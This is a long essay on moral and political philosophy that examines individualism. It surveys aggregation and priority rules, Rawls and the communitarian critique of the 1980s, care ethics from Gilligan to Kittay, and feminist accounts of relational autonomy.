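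Parfit argues against the rule that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of people an extra minute each. A year contains about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, applying the rule once on behalf of each person would give everyone an extra year. If we instead gave everyone else a minute each time, everyone would gain about two years. So the rule leaves everyone worse off, even though it was meant to protect individuals.

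This argument works well against the rule as a standing policy. But in the repeated case, each person's many small gains fall within a single life, and the separateness of persons gives no reason to object to that. In a single choice, one person loses a year and nobody gains more than a minute. Chappell and Meissner reply that the value of each choice does not depend on the others, so if choosing the extra minute a million times is better than choosing the extra year a million times, choosing the minute once is better than choosing the year once. A critic who thinks that what matters is how the gains fall within each life will not accept that the choices are independent in this way.

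In *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, Norcross (2008) divides the separateness-of-persons objection into two denials. Some critics deny that we can add up goods and harms to find out which outcome is better, a position he considers untenable. Others deny that we can do so to find out what we ought to do. He thinks this second denial depends on distinctions, such as the one between killing and letting die, whose moral importance consequentialists already reject. He concludes that the separateness of persons poses no special threat to them. If he is right, the objection cannot refute utilitarians from a premise they already accept, but his argument gives people who believe in those distinctions no reason to doubt them.

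Brink argues that a consequentialist can treat fair distribution as good in itself, and so prefer the equal split while still aiming for the best outcome. On his view, the separateness of persons raises the question of how to combine different people's claims but does not answer it. He defends selective aggregation, which permits adding claims together in some cases but not others. This approach might let a greater number of lives outweigh a smaller number, but not let any number of headaches outweigh a life. It is difficult to say where the line falls without simply listing the cases.

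### Why priority rules may fail too

Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons*, argues that prioritarians neglect the separateness of persons in much the same way as utilitarians do. Prioritarians seem to respect the difference between Ana and Ben, because they ask whose life a benefit would improve. But one of his objections is that they overlook prudential justifications, which appeal to a person's own interests.

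Suppose, with the numbers from the earlier example, that Ana is the only person involved and a friend must choose for her between 10 units for certain and a coin toss that gives her 25 or 1. The toss is worth 13 on average, so if the units measure how well her life goes, it is the better bet for her. But the average of the square roots is 3 for the toss and 3.16 for the certain 10, so a friend who follows the priority rule will refuse the toss, although nobody else has a claim that could justify the refusal. The prioritarian prefers 10 and 10 to 25 and 1 whether the numbers stand for two people or for two ways that one person's life might go. The utilitarian also treats the two cases alike, but prefers 25 and 1.

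A prioritarian could instead take the square root of Ana's average prospect, which would favour the toss. But the trouble returns when Ana and Ben toss a coin to decide who gets 25 and who gets 1. Each has an average prospect of 13, so the revised rule favours the toss over 10 each, even though one of them is certain to end up with 1.

Otsuka's other objection concerns competing claims. Chappell describes a choice between helping Jane, who already exists, and ensuring that a future person has a better life. If the future person would be Jim either way, he has a claim that competes with Jane's. If the second option would instead bring a different, happier person into existence, Jim has no complaint when we help Jane, because we could not have made him better off. Otsuka thinks this makes helping Jane easier to justify. Chappell replies that a theory can recognize the difference without changing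 its verdict, by holding that there is something to regret for Jim's sake only if he could have been better off.

### Individualist about value but not about distribution

Rawls denied that utilitarianism is individualistic, at least when its supporters reach it by extending one person's principle of choice to everyone. He called this a curious anomaly, because people usually think of utilitarianism as individualistic. He saw good reasons for the usual view, since utilitarians defended liberty and held that the good of a society consists of the advantages its individual members enjoy. Relational critics make the opposite charge, that utilitarians are too individualist because they value a friendship or a community only for what it does for each person in it.

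Both charges can be correct. Nozick describes utilitarian reasoning as a table like the one above, with a row for each policy and a column for each individual. The table has no column for the friendship between two people, or for a town or its language. Leaving these out is value individualism, and it is what the relational critics object to. Harsanyi's Pareto indifference expresses much the same idea, that if no individual prefers one of two prospects to the other, neither is better. The utilitarian then adds up each row and looks only at the total, so that 25 and 1 count the same as 13 and 13. Rawls objects to this second step.

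A remedy for one complaint may therefore not address the other. Maximin and the square-root rule change how we combine the columns, but the columns still represent only individuals. Adding a column for the town would satisfy some holists but strengthen Rawls's and Nozick's objection, because the town's gain could then outweigh Ben's loss. Relationalists need not add a column. They can say that Ana owes Ben something because he is her brother, which is a claim about who owes what to whom, not about how much good there is.

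Suppose that each of the language teacher's neighbours would gain a little if she stayed, and that together they would gain more than she would lose. A utilitarian who looked only at this sum would tell her to stay. Rawls and Nozick give her a good reply, that her life is not a resource for improving the town's total. This is a strong argument for normative individualism, but it leaves open whether being her father's daughter gives her a reason to stay. Even Taurek allows for such a reason. He repeatedly qualifies his argument with the words "special obligations apart", and he mentions what a child owes to a parent as a possible example.

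## The communitarian critique of the 1980s and the liberal replies

In the 1980s several philosophers, chiefly Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer, attacked the picture of the person they found in Rawls's idea of a contract. They drew on Aristotle and on Hegel's account of ethical life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* explains, none of them identified with a communitarian movement, and the label usually came from their critics.

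### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing together, once and for all, the principles that will govern the main institutions of their society. In this "original position", the parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or temperament, or even what they regard as a good life. Each wants to advance his own aims, whatever they turn out to be, and takes no interest in anyone else's. Rawls denies that this makes them egoists, because their aims need not be wealth or power and may well be religious.

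The veil prevents anyone from tailoring principles to his own case. A man who knew he was rich might call welfare taxes unjust, and one who knew he was poor would probably say the opposite. Rawls thinks people who knew neither would choose equal basic rights, and would allow inequalities of wealth and authority only where these benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular. They would reject utilitarianism, since nobody would have a reason to accept a lasting loss so that others might gain more. The original position expresses a form of normative individualism because it tests principles by whether each person could accept them.

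### Sandel on the self and its ends

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Sandel asked what people would have to be like for such a choice to show what they owe one another. Rawls had written that the self is prior to the ends it affirms. Sandel took this to mean that a person has all her aims and ties as an owner has possessions, and remains the same person whichever of them she gives up. He later called such a person the "unencumbered self".

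Sandel objected that some attachments partly make us who we are. He thought we discover that we belong to a family or a people, and he called such belonging "not merely an attribute but a constituent" of identity. The language teacher did not choose to be her father's daughter or to grow up speaking the town's language. If she set both aside and asked what she wanted, it is unclear who would be asking. Sandel thought that a self without any such ties would have no character to consult when it deliberated, and could only weigh the strength of the desires it happened to have. On his view, people often learn what to do by working out who they already are.

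Rawls had argued that nobody deserves his natural talents and that society may regard their distribution as a common asset. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, notes Sandel's charge that this violates Rawls's own principle that persons are distinct. If nothing deeper than a contract connects the talented to everyone else, a society that puts their talents to work for the worst off seems to use some people for the sake of others. Rawls later answered that the common asset is only the distribution of talents, meaning the fact that people's abilities differ and complement one another, and that each person's talents remain his own. This removes the inconsistency, provided that the talented have a reason to share the gains. Rawls thinks they do, because they can prosper only if others willingly cooperate with them.

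In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1985) replied to Sandel's main objection by calling the original position a "device of representation". The parties do not know their social position because we already believe that occupying a position is no reason to favour principles that benefit the people in it. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing for principles without appealing to their own social position. Rawls argued that doing so no more commits us to a theory of the self than playing Monopoly commits us to thinking that we are landlords in a desperate rivalry.

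Rawls then distinguished two kinds of identity. A citizen's public identity consists of her basic rights and duties, which stay the same if she changes her religion. Her nonpublic identity includes convictions and loyalties that she may be unable to imagine herself without. Saul of Tarsus's conversion into Paul the Apostle changed only his nonpublic identity. Rawls also counted the flourishing of the people and associations we love as part of our own conception of the good.

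Rawls accepted much of what Sandel had said about personal life and denied only that it matters for the rights of citizens. This reply protects his theory of justice but narrows it, because he now offers it as a political conception and not as a general moral theory. The reply does not help anyone who wants to defend strict individualism in ethics.

In 1994 Sandel questioned whether people can always set their deepest convictions aside, even in politics. In his 1858 debates with Abraham Lincoln, Stephen Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on whether slavery was wrong. Lincoln answered that such neutrality made sense only for someone who did not think it wrong. Rawls can side with Lincoln, since he treats the rejection of slavery as a fixed point that any conception of justice must respect. But he draws his fixed points from convictions that a democratic public already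 shares, and Americans did not share this one in 1858.

Barman and Panda (2025), in *Reassessing the Self*, argue that Sandel misread Rawls. They say he took the parties in a thought experiment as an account of what persons are really like, and so treated a method as a metaphysical claim. They still credit him with raising important questions about community and identity.

Barman and Panda's reassessment shows that one can hold Rawls's theory without believing in an unencumbered self. It is less convincing as a verdict on Sandel's reading of the 1971 book, because it relies heavily on what Rawls wrote later. Rawls himself was more cautious. He doubted that the book called for Sandel's interpretation, but he said the essential point was whether one could understand the theory in the newer way. The remark that the self is prior to its ends also comes from a late chapter of the book about the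 unity of a person's life, where Rawls is no longer describing only the parties behind the veil.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gave a different reply in his 1989 book *Liberalism, Community and Culture*. He argued that liberals need not believe in a self without attachments. They need only hold that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination". A person can question any one of her commitments while relying on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an oppressed woman, who has a fundamental interest in being able to question what her tradition tells her about being a good wife and mother.

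A communitarian may answer that some ties are too deep to revise. Perhaps nobody can decide to stop loving his mother, and an Inuit person cannot decide to stop being Inuit. But someone who cannot give up a tie can still judge what it requires. The teacher may be unable to stop feeling like her father's daughter and still ask whether a daughter must give up her career. That is all Kymlicka needs to defend her right to decide. Sandel could accept this and still insist that some of the reasons she weighs come from ties she never chose.

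### MacIntyre on practices and traditions

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argued that in modern disputes about war, abortion or the distribution of wealth, each side reasons validly from its premises, but the premises have nothing in common. One side appeals to rights and the other to consequences, and nobody can say how to weigh one against the other. He thought people once had a shared standard because they agreed on what a human life was for. In the same way, we can call a watch that keeps poor time a bad watch because we know what watches are for. In his account, modern philosophers gave up the idea that human beings have a purpose but kept the moral rules that had served that purpose, and then could not justify the rules.

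MacIntyre tried to recover a standard in three stages, beginning with what he called practices. A practice is a complex cooperative activity, established in a society, with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people achieve goods internal to the activity, which they can get only through it or one very like it. Farming and architecture are practices, but planting turnips and laying bricks are not.

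MacIntyre's example is a clever child who has no wish to learn chess. An adult offers him sweets for playing and more for winning. Sweets are external to chess, since he could get them in many other ways. As long as he plays only for sweets, he has no reason not to cheat if he can get away with it. He may later come to enjoy the game's analysis, imagination and intensity, and if he cheats then, he defeats only himself. To reach these internal goods, he has to accept the judgement of better players, admit his mistakes and treat opponents fairly. The standards of a practice are shared and can be objective, so a beginner who thinks his weak move is brilliant is wrong. MacIntyre defines a virtue, at this first stage, as a quality that people need to achieve the goods internal to practices.

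Practices can conflict, as when the teacher has to choose between her pupils and her father. She therefore needs some idea of what would make her life go well as a whole. MacIntyre argues that we understand actions, and lives, as parts of stories. A man digging in his garden may be exercising, preparing for winter or pleasing his wife, and we can tell which only if we know the story his digging belongs to. Each person's story begins in a family, a city and a nation, with debts and expectations already in place. A tradition, in MacIntyre's sense, is an argument that generations of people carry on about the goods they pursue together. He concludes, in words that Etzioni (1990) quotes, that a person's good is "one and the same as the good of those others" with whom he is bound in community.

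The obvious difficulty is that traditions conflict. Matravers and Pike (2003), in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*, note that such an approach seems to leave its supporters unable to answer the charge of relativism. MacIntyre answered the charge in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) by arguing that one tradition can defeat another. The followers of one tradition may meet a problem that they cannot solve in their own terms, then find that a rival tradition solves it and explains why they failed. This is a plausible account of how reasonable people change their minds. But it cannot decide between two traditions that are both in good order, which is often the situation in disputes about abortion.

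Traditions can also be unjust. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the political theorist Susan Moller Okin asked what a woman today could find in traditions whose leading thinkers had excluded women from the best kind of life. Aristotle, on whom MacIntyre chiefly relies, also excluded slaves. Walzer faced a similar problem. In 1983 he held that principles of distribution depend on what a society's members understand its goods to mean, and he gave Indian caste society as an example that might be just by its own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few readers were inspired by this example and that many Indian thinkers regard caste as a legacy to overcome.

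MacIntyre said that we find our moral identity in communities but need not accept their moral limitations, and he allowed that some practices might be evil. People therefore need some way to judge a practice from outside it, and skill in the practice does not supply one. An excellent chess player can tell whether a move is good, but that skill does not help them judge whether someone with a sick child should spend the evening playing.

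Liberals also deny that modern people share as little as MacIntyre supposed. Rawls points out that hardly anyone in a democracy now defends religious persecution or slavery, and he wants to work out principles from such settled convictions. He leaves people free to disagree about the purpose of life because he thinks that, since the Reformation, only the oppressive use of state power could make them agree. Rawls's approach itself appeals to a tradition, as he acknowledges when he says that he starts from within a certain political tradition.

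### Taylor on what free people owe their society

In "Atomism", Taylor argued against Nozick, who treated individual rights as basic and any duty to belong to a society as one people take on by consent. Taylor's argument applies even to people who care nothing for tradition. In *Does Basing Rights on Autonomy Imply Obligations of Political Allegiance?*, Nickel (2010) outlines the reasoning.

1. People have rights to important liberties because they have a capacity for autonomy, that is, for choosing how to live.
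2. Anyone who bases rights on this capacity must also think that people ought to develop it, in themselves and in others.
3. Most people cannot develop it without a certain kind of society and political order.
4. So anyone who asserts these rights must accept a duty to belong to such a society and support it.

This is a strong charge in the sense set out earlier, because Taylor starts from a claim Nozick makes and derives one Nozick denies. It does not apply to Rawls, who devoted the last part of *A Theory of Justice* to the social conditions in which people acquire a sense of justice.

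Nozick's best defence is to reject the second step. He can say that a right requires others to leave my choices alone, but not to promote my capacity to choose. Taylor would ask why the capacity deserves such protection. He thinks that if it matters enough that no one may override it, we cannot be indifferent when children grow up without it. A libertarian could reply that we can respect something without promoting it, as we respect people's religious vows without encouraging anyone to take them. But most libertarians praise the free and self-directed life, so they cannot easily give this reply.

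Suppose we grant the first three steps. Whether they establish a duty to belong to a society or only a duty to support one depends on what people need society for. To develop the capacity to choose, children need schools, families, and a culture in which people expect to make their own decisions. The teacher already has that capacity and will not lose it by moving to another free country. She may owe something for her upbringing, and she may have a duty to help give the next generation the same chance. But the argument doesn't require her to meet these duties in her own town, and she can meet them by paying taxes, voting or sending money home, and perhaps by supporting schools where she settles.

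Taylor also replies that people keep their sense of themselves as free only while they live among others who recognise their right to decide and who deliberate with them about public matters. That would rule out general withdrawal from society and gives some support to a duty to take part in the public life of some free society, but it would not establish which one. To show that someone has a duty to stay in her community, Taylor would need Sandel's claim that this community is part of who she is, or the claim that she owes a duty to these particular people.

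A normative individualist can accept the duty of support, since its purpose is to enable individual people to choose. If the second step holds, Taylor refutes only the doctrine that we can have rights of this kind without any equally basic duties to sustain the society that makes those rights possible.

### Irreducibly social goods

Taylor went further in his 1990 essay "Irreducibly Social Goods". He called public goods such as clean air and national defence decomposable, because they are good only through the separate benefits that individuals get from them. He argued that a culture, a language or a friendship is not decomposable in this way. Réaume draws a similar contrast between clean air and participatory goods.

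Charles Taylor's argument about culture starts from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between *parole*, a single act of speech, and *langue*, the whole system of the language. Individuals perform every act of speech, but a sentence means something only because the language already exists. In the same way, a person can value a graceful performance or a heroic act only because a culture has given such things their meaning. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, explains why Taylor thinks it is a confusion to treat culture as a means to these experiences. Something is a means only if we can describe the end separately and imagine reaching it in another way, and nobody can describe the satisfaction of speaking a language well without referring to the language. Taylor concludes that cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

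Friendship is irreducibly social for another reason. Part of what each friend values is that both understand the friendship and value it together. Two people enjoying the same sunshine need not share their enjoyment in this way. If one friend were only pretending, the other would still have pleasant evenings but no friendship.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends value individualism against Taylor. He argues that groups have no interests beyond those of their members, so a language can only be good for the people who speak it. Keba replies that this does not refute Taylor, who agrees that goods are always for individuals. Taylor claims that we cannot understand the value of some goods by looking at each person in isolation.

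If Keba is right, friendship is no counterexample to value individualism, because friendship, like any participatory good, can still be good for each friend. But the individualist must give up the idea that we could first list what Ana gets and what Ben gets, then define the friendship as the sum of the two lists. Utilitarians who measure well-being person by person can accept this, as long as they count the shared friendship in both people's well-being.

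The language is a harder case. Suppose the children of the teacher's town grow up speaking only the national language and live as well as their grandparents did. The old speakers lose something, and a value individualist can count their loss. After they die, nobody is worse off, yet many people would still feel that something valuable had disappeared. They could be right only if the language had value beyond its value for anyone. Taylor's comparison with Saussure does not establish this, because it shows only that speakers of a language cannot treat it as a replaceable tool.

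Taylor reasons that culture is valuable because human agency depends on it. Keba objects that whatever culture depends on must then be valuable for the same reason, including brute facts such as biological death, which every culture has to interpret. He thinks it arbitrary to stop at culture. Taylor could answer that a language partly constitutes what its speakers do, while natural facts only set limits on what they do. That seems a real difference, but Keba's point still counts against any simple inference from "we could not act without it" to "it is good". Taylor draws the political conclusion that a community such as Quebec should have the autonomy to protect its culture. Even if a shared good is a proper concern of public policy, that does not settle whether anyone has to give up a career for it.

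### Communities that oppress

Many critics of the communitarians worried less about their arguments than about where those arguments might lead. In her 1985 article "Communitarian Critics of Liberalism", which Matravers and Pike reprint, the political theorist Amy Gutmann recalled the Puritans of seventeenth-century Salem, whose settled community and strong sense of the common good led them to hunt witches. She remarked that the communitarian critics want us to live in Salem but not to believe in witches. She thought they relied on false choices, as if our identities had to be either wholly independent of our communities or wholly fixed by them. She hoped communitarian values would improve a society with liberal rights, but did not think they could replace those rights.

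Feminist writers shared some of the communitarians' doubts about the isolated chooser, and the next generation developed accounts of autonomy that take relationships seriously. But they also criticized the communities that communitarians praised. In "Feminism and Modern Friendship" (1989), the philosopher Marilyn Friedman pointed out that unchosen communities such as families, neighbourhoods and nations have often exploited women and excluded outsiders. She recommended also considering friendships and the groups people join in cities, where many women have found support that their families refused them. The political theorist Elizabeth Frazer later argued that talk of community has often served to justify hierarchy and hide conflict.

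These worries are compatible with Sandel's and Taylor's views of the self, but they bring back the difficulty in Bradley's argument: a community may form a person without her owing it whatever its members expect. The communitarians mostly agreed, since none of them wanted to abolish freedom of religion or the right to divorce. Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, warns that Sandel risks undermining his own position because he implicitly relies on the liberal principles he attacks.

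### Why the critique keeps returning

By the early 1990s philosophers had largely stopped arguing about the liberal self. In *The Communitarian Critique of Liberalism*, Walzer (1990) had already predicted that the argument would fade and come back, comparing it to the recurring fashion for pleated trousers.

Walzer found two incompatible complaints in the work of his allies. Some communitarians, following the young Marx and MacIntyre, say that liberal theory describes modern life accurately, and that people have become isolated individuals with no common values. Others say that liberal theory misdescribes modern life, because everyone still has parents, neighbours and fellow citizens and only lacks the words to say what these mean. Walzer asked what people could do except put justice first, as Rawls does, if they really are strangers to one another. If they are deeply connected, the claim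 that society is falling apart becomes less convincing.

Andrew Jason Cohen's *Does Communitarianism Require Individual Independence?* (2000) takes the same difficulty further. Communitarians may say that beneath our individualism we all have a deeper desire for community. They also think that society makes us what we are and that our society is individualist, so they have to explain where the desire comes from. If it doesn't come from society, part of the self is independent of society after all. They could answer that a society may shape people in more than one way, through both its markets and its families. But then they can no longer claim that everyone shares the desire, and liberals are happy to let those who do form communities of their own.

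Walzer thought each complaint partly true. He described Americans as constantly on the move, changing their homes, social class, marriages and political loyalties more readily than almost any earlier people. Yet inherited ties survive, and the best way to predict how an American would vote was still to ask how his or her parents had voted. Walzer defined liberalism, most simply, as the theory that justifies this freedom to move, and communitarianism as the occasional expression of the sadness that comes with it. He thought that only a harsh use of state power could stop the movement, and he did not want that. The teacher who accepts the job abroad is exercising this freedom. Liberal principles protect her decision, but they do not make up for what her father and her pupils lose, and Walzer expected the critique to return because of losses like theirs.

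## Care ethics and relational autonomy

Care ethics starts from the relation between a person who needs care and the person who provides it, a more ordinary relation than membership of a nation or a tradition. The debate began in psychology, over how to score people's answers to a moral dilemma.

### Kohlberg, Gilligan and the Heinz dilemma

From the late 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg gave people moral dilemmas and scored their reasons, whichever answer they chose. He sorted the reasons into six stages. At the first two, people think of punishment and of what they can get in return. At the third they want to be good in the eyes of those close to them, and at the fourth they want to uphold law and order. At the fifth they appeal to a social contract, and at the sixth to universal principles of justice, which may oblige them to break an unjust law. Govrin (2014) points out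 in *From ethics of care to psychology of care* that the scale owed a great deal to Kant.

In the best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer. A druggist has a drug that might save her, but he charges ten times what it costs him to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay the rest later. Should Heinz steal the drug?

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, compared two eleven-year-olds' answers in her book *In a Different Voice* (1982). Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. He called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy thought that Heinz should not steal and that his wife should not die either. She suggested that he might borrow the money, and pointed out that if he went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her. She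 thought he and the druggist would find something better than stealing if they talked for long enough. Kohlberg's method placed her a full stage below Jake.

Gilligan argued that Amy had answered a different question from Jake's. Jake asked whether Heinz's wife's right to life outweighs the druggist's right to his property. Amy assumed that someone should meet the wife's need and asked how Heinz could do so without damaging the relationships everyone depended on. She thought the druggist was at fault for failing to respond. A defender of Kohlberg can say that Amy dodged the puzzle, which stipulates that nothing else has worked. But real problems seldom rule out every alternative, and Kohlberg's method gave no credit for looking for one, which is part of good judgement.

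Kohlberg had built his scale on interviews with boys. Gilligan wanted to hear women reason about a choice of their own, so she studied 29 women who were deciding whether to end a pregnancy. In NYU Skirball's *Disrupting the Story* (2026), Gilligan recalls that the interviewers asked the women how they would describe themselves to themselves and how they had been thinking about the pregnancy. She found three outlooks. Some women thought mainly of their own survival, and others thought that being good meant sacrificing themselves. The women she considered most mature had come to see that neglecting themselves also meant hurting someone.

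### Is care a women's morality?

Many readers took Gilligan to claim that women reason from care and men from justice. The evidence for a large difference is weak. Govrin describes a review by the psychologist Lawrence Walker, who found that men and women generally scored alike on Kohlberg's scale. Where men scored higher, they also had more education. Gilligan replied that her point was about what people focus on, not how high they score.

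In *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), Jaffee and Hyde tested that point with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They drew on 95 reports about justice reasoning and 160 about care reasoning, according to a table in Hyde's *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis*. They measured the gap between the sexes by *d*, men's average score minus women's, divided by the typical spread of scores within each sex. Women scored higher on care (*d* = −0.28), and men scored higher on justice (*d* = 0.19).

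Both gaps are small. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each sex, about 61 per cent of women score above the average man on care, and about 58 per cent of men score above the average woman on justice. With no difference between the sexes, both figures would be 50 per cent. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that their findings do not strongly support the claim that women predominantly use care and men predominantly use justice. Gilligan's later work is consistent with this conclusion. In a passage quoted in *The Wonder of Interpersonal Relationships VIc*, she describes a 1988 study of medical students in which a third of the women and half the men considered justice alone, while the other half of the men also considered care.

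Gilligan's criticism of Kohlberg's scale does not depend on a sex difference. If Amy's way of thinking is sound, Kohlberg was wrong to rank it below Jake's, even if as many boys as girls think like Amy. Whether it is sound is a philosophical question that no survey of who uses it can settle. Govrin remarks that care ethics is "dying as a moral psychology but prospering as an ethical theory".

### Noddings and Held on what care is

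The philosopher of education Nel Noddings gave the first full account of care as an ethical theory in *Caring* (1984). She describes a relation between two people, the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The one-caring attends to the other person's situation as he experiences it and for a time puts her energy into his projects instead of her own. The relation is complete only when the cared-for responds, as a baby does by smiling or a pupil by pursuing his own work with new interest. Caring often comes naturally. When it doesn't, a person can draw on her memories of caring and being cared for, and on her wish to remain someone who cares. Noddings thought this wish could produce obligations without any universal principle.

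In *The Ethics of Care* (2006), Virginia Held treats care as both a practice and a value. The practice is meeting the needs of particular people for whom we have taken responsibility. The value is a standard for judging this work and the relations in which people do it. A father who changes every nappy on time but resents his child does the work badly by this standard. Held thinks feelings such as sympathy help us see what someone needs, so a person who reasons without them may overlook those needs.

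Held also insists that the caring relation matters, not only a caring disposition in one person. Here her view conflicts with strict individualism. Suppose two nurses meet a patient's needs equally well, but one cares about him and the other only acts the part, so skilfully that he never notices. Held can say that the second relation lacks something, but a value individualist who counts only the patient's experiences cannot. A value individualist who thinks real concern is itself good for the patient can agree with Held about the case and disagree only about whether the good belongs to the patient or to the relation.

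### Kittay's argument from dependence

Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) draws on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive and physical disabilities and needs help with nearly everything.

1. Everyone is wholly dependent as an infant, many people are again in illness or old age, and some are for their whole lives.
2. Dependants survive only because someone does what Kittay calls dependency work.
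3. People who do this work have less time and freedom to earn a living or press their own claims, so they come to depend on others for support.
4. A theory of justice that starts with independent equals therefore leaves out dependants and also the people who look after them.

Kittay's main target is Rawls, who treats citizens as fully cooperating members of society over a complete life. Rawls knew that people fall ill and grow old, but he treated full cooperation as a simplification and postponed the hard cases. Kittay replies that dependence is too common for a theory to leave until the end, since the terms that independent people agree on already decide who will provide care and what burdens they will bear. Code (1988) had similarly complained in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that contract theorists imagine contractors who are male, adult, self-supporting and psychologically self-sufficient.

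The language teacher's case illustrates Kittay's point. If she looks after her father, she loses the job abroad and perhaps some of her work at home, while her neighbours keep their careers and contribute nothing. Many moral philosophers would ask only whether she should stay, but Kittay would also ask what the town owes her if she does.

### Can a contract cover dependants and carers?

Rawls's contract extends fairly easily to temporary dependence. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties know that they were once infants and may one day be frail, so out of prudence they would want a just society to guarantee good care. They also do not know whether they will have to care for a relative themselves. They would therefore want pay, pensions and time off for carers, and might well accept the principle that society owes carers enough support to care for others without ruining themselves. Kittay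 calls this principle *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a mother while the mother looks after her baby.

Lifelong dependence is harder for contract theory to accommodate. If justice consists of fair terms between people who cooperate for mutual benefit, someone who can never contribute has no claim under it. A contract theorist can appoint a trustee to speak for Sesha behind the veil of ignorance, but cannot use the contract to justify the appointment, because the parties have to know whom they represent before they can agree on anything.

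T. M. Scanlon's version of contract theory avoids part of this trouble because it asks which principles people could not reasonably reject rather than who benefits from cooperation. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he allows for trustees and says that the mere fact of being born to human beings is a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans. Scanlon, a leading contract theorist, thus appeals to a relation to explain why someone counts, much as Kittay does when she bases equality on the fact that each of us is "some mother's child".

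A status individualist does not have to follow him. Sesha enjoys music and can suffer and be happy, and these are intrinsic properties. Anyone who thinks they are sufficient for moral status can grant it to Sesha without mentioning her mother. This requires rejecting the idea that we owe justice only to those who can cooperate with us, but many individualists never held it. Kittay's argument therefore defeats theories that base justice on contracts for mutual advantage, but not normative individualism. The support she wants for carers can be justified entirely by what individual carers and dependants need.

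Even the extended contract, which can secure a wage for carers, does not explain why the person now holding the baby may not put it down and leave. Kittay thinks the duty to stay arises because the baby needs care and the carer is the one in a position to give it, whether or not she ever agreed to do so. Kittay's argument therefore raises the question of why particular ties bind people.

### Two claims about autonomy and relations

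Autonomy, in the sense most feminist writers use, means acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Early feminist critics distrusted it because they associated it with the self-made man who needs nobody. Code thought philosophers had become obsessed with autonomy, but she denied that people must choose between it and interdependence, and she thought women could hardly do without it in their struggle against oppression. Mackenzie and Stoljar's (2000) *Relational autonomy* collected attempts to rebuild the concept instead of abandoning it. They use "relational autonomy" for a family of views that share the premise that social relations shape people and that an account of self-government has to allow for this.

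They disagree about how relations matter. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, separates two claims:

- The causal claim is that certain relationships and social surroundings help people develop autonomy and keep exercising it.
- The constitutive claim is that a person's social surroundings or standing are part of what her autonomy consists in.

The causal and constitutive claims differ about a case in which a woman's circumstances change but her mind does not. Suppose that a new law forbids her to travel, work or choose her children's school without a male relative's consent. On the first morning she has not yet heard of it, so her skills of reflection are unchanged. Someone who accepts only the causal claim will say that she is as autonomous as ever, although the law may reduce her autonomy in time. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim can say that she has already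 lost some of it.

The causal claim, like Taylor's point that people need a certain kind of society to become able to choose, refutes only atomism. The constitutive claim is a stronger objection to individualism, because liberals often say that individuals deserve protection because they are autonomous. If autonomy consists partly in how others treat a person, it is not an intrinsic property, and basing moral status on it implies that slaves have less status than their masters. Status individualists can avoid this conclusion by basing status on the *capacity* for autonomy, which enslaved people plainly have.

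### The Deferential Wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his career. Her husband does not defer to her in anything, so she isn't trading favours. She is content, tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and counts any she does form as less important than his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes how rival theories treat her case.

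| Philosopher | What autonomy requires | Is she autonomous? | How relations matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marilyn Friedman | Reflecting on one's wants and endorsing them | Yes, if deference is what she really cares about, though less than a woman who rejects such norms | Causally |
| Paul Benson | Regarding oneself as fit to answer for one's conduct | No, if she has lost that sense of her own worth | Constitutively |
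| Andrea Westlund | Being ready to answer other people's criticism of one's commitments | Almost certainly not | Constitutively |
| Thomas Hill | Respecting oneself as a moral equal | No, because of what she prefers | Constitutively |
| Marina Oshana | Actual power over the important parts of one's life | No, whatever she prefers | Constitutively |

Friedman's view has the advantage that it does not require an autonomous woman to want what feminists want, and it protects people from helpers who think they know better. Its weakness is that the same upbringing may have produced both a woman's preferences and the standards she uses to review them. For example, a successful student who has learned to judge her worth by her looks may think carefully about the time and money she spends on her appearance and approve of all of it.

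John Christman suggests a historical test of whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she looked into how she came to have it. Benson objects that people who have absorbed a norm deeply enough would not resist it even then.

Oshana avoids the problem by looking at the wife's situation rather than her thoughts. Oshana argues that the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Oddly, this view counts a newly released prisoner who wants to go back to prison as autonomous, provided that he can reason competently, because nobody now controls his life. It also implies that a woman who has thought hard about a strict religious life, and defends it well, lacks autonomy as long as others control her daily affairs.

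Westlund disagrees. She imagines two women who both accept a subordinate place in a fundamentalist community. Only one is willing to hear objections and reply to them, and Westlund counts her as self-governing, even if the objections never change her mind. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* examines how Oshana and Westlund reached conflicting conclusions about the same example, a woman living under the Taliban.

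People often use the concept of autonomy to decide whether others may interfere in someone's life, and Oshana's view is dangerous for that purpose. If a woman's circumstances deprive her of autonomy, officials may feel free to ignore what she says she wants, which takes away still more of her control. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that in an unjust world constitutive accounts cannot limit paternalism or serve as an ideal of character, and that they end up recommending actions that reinforce oppression.

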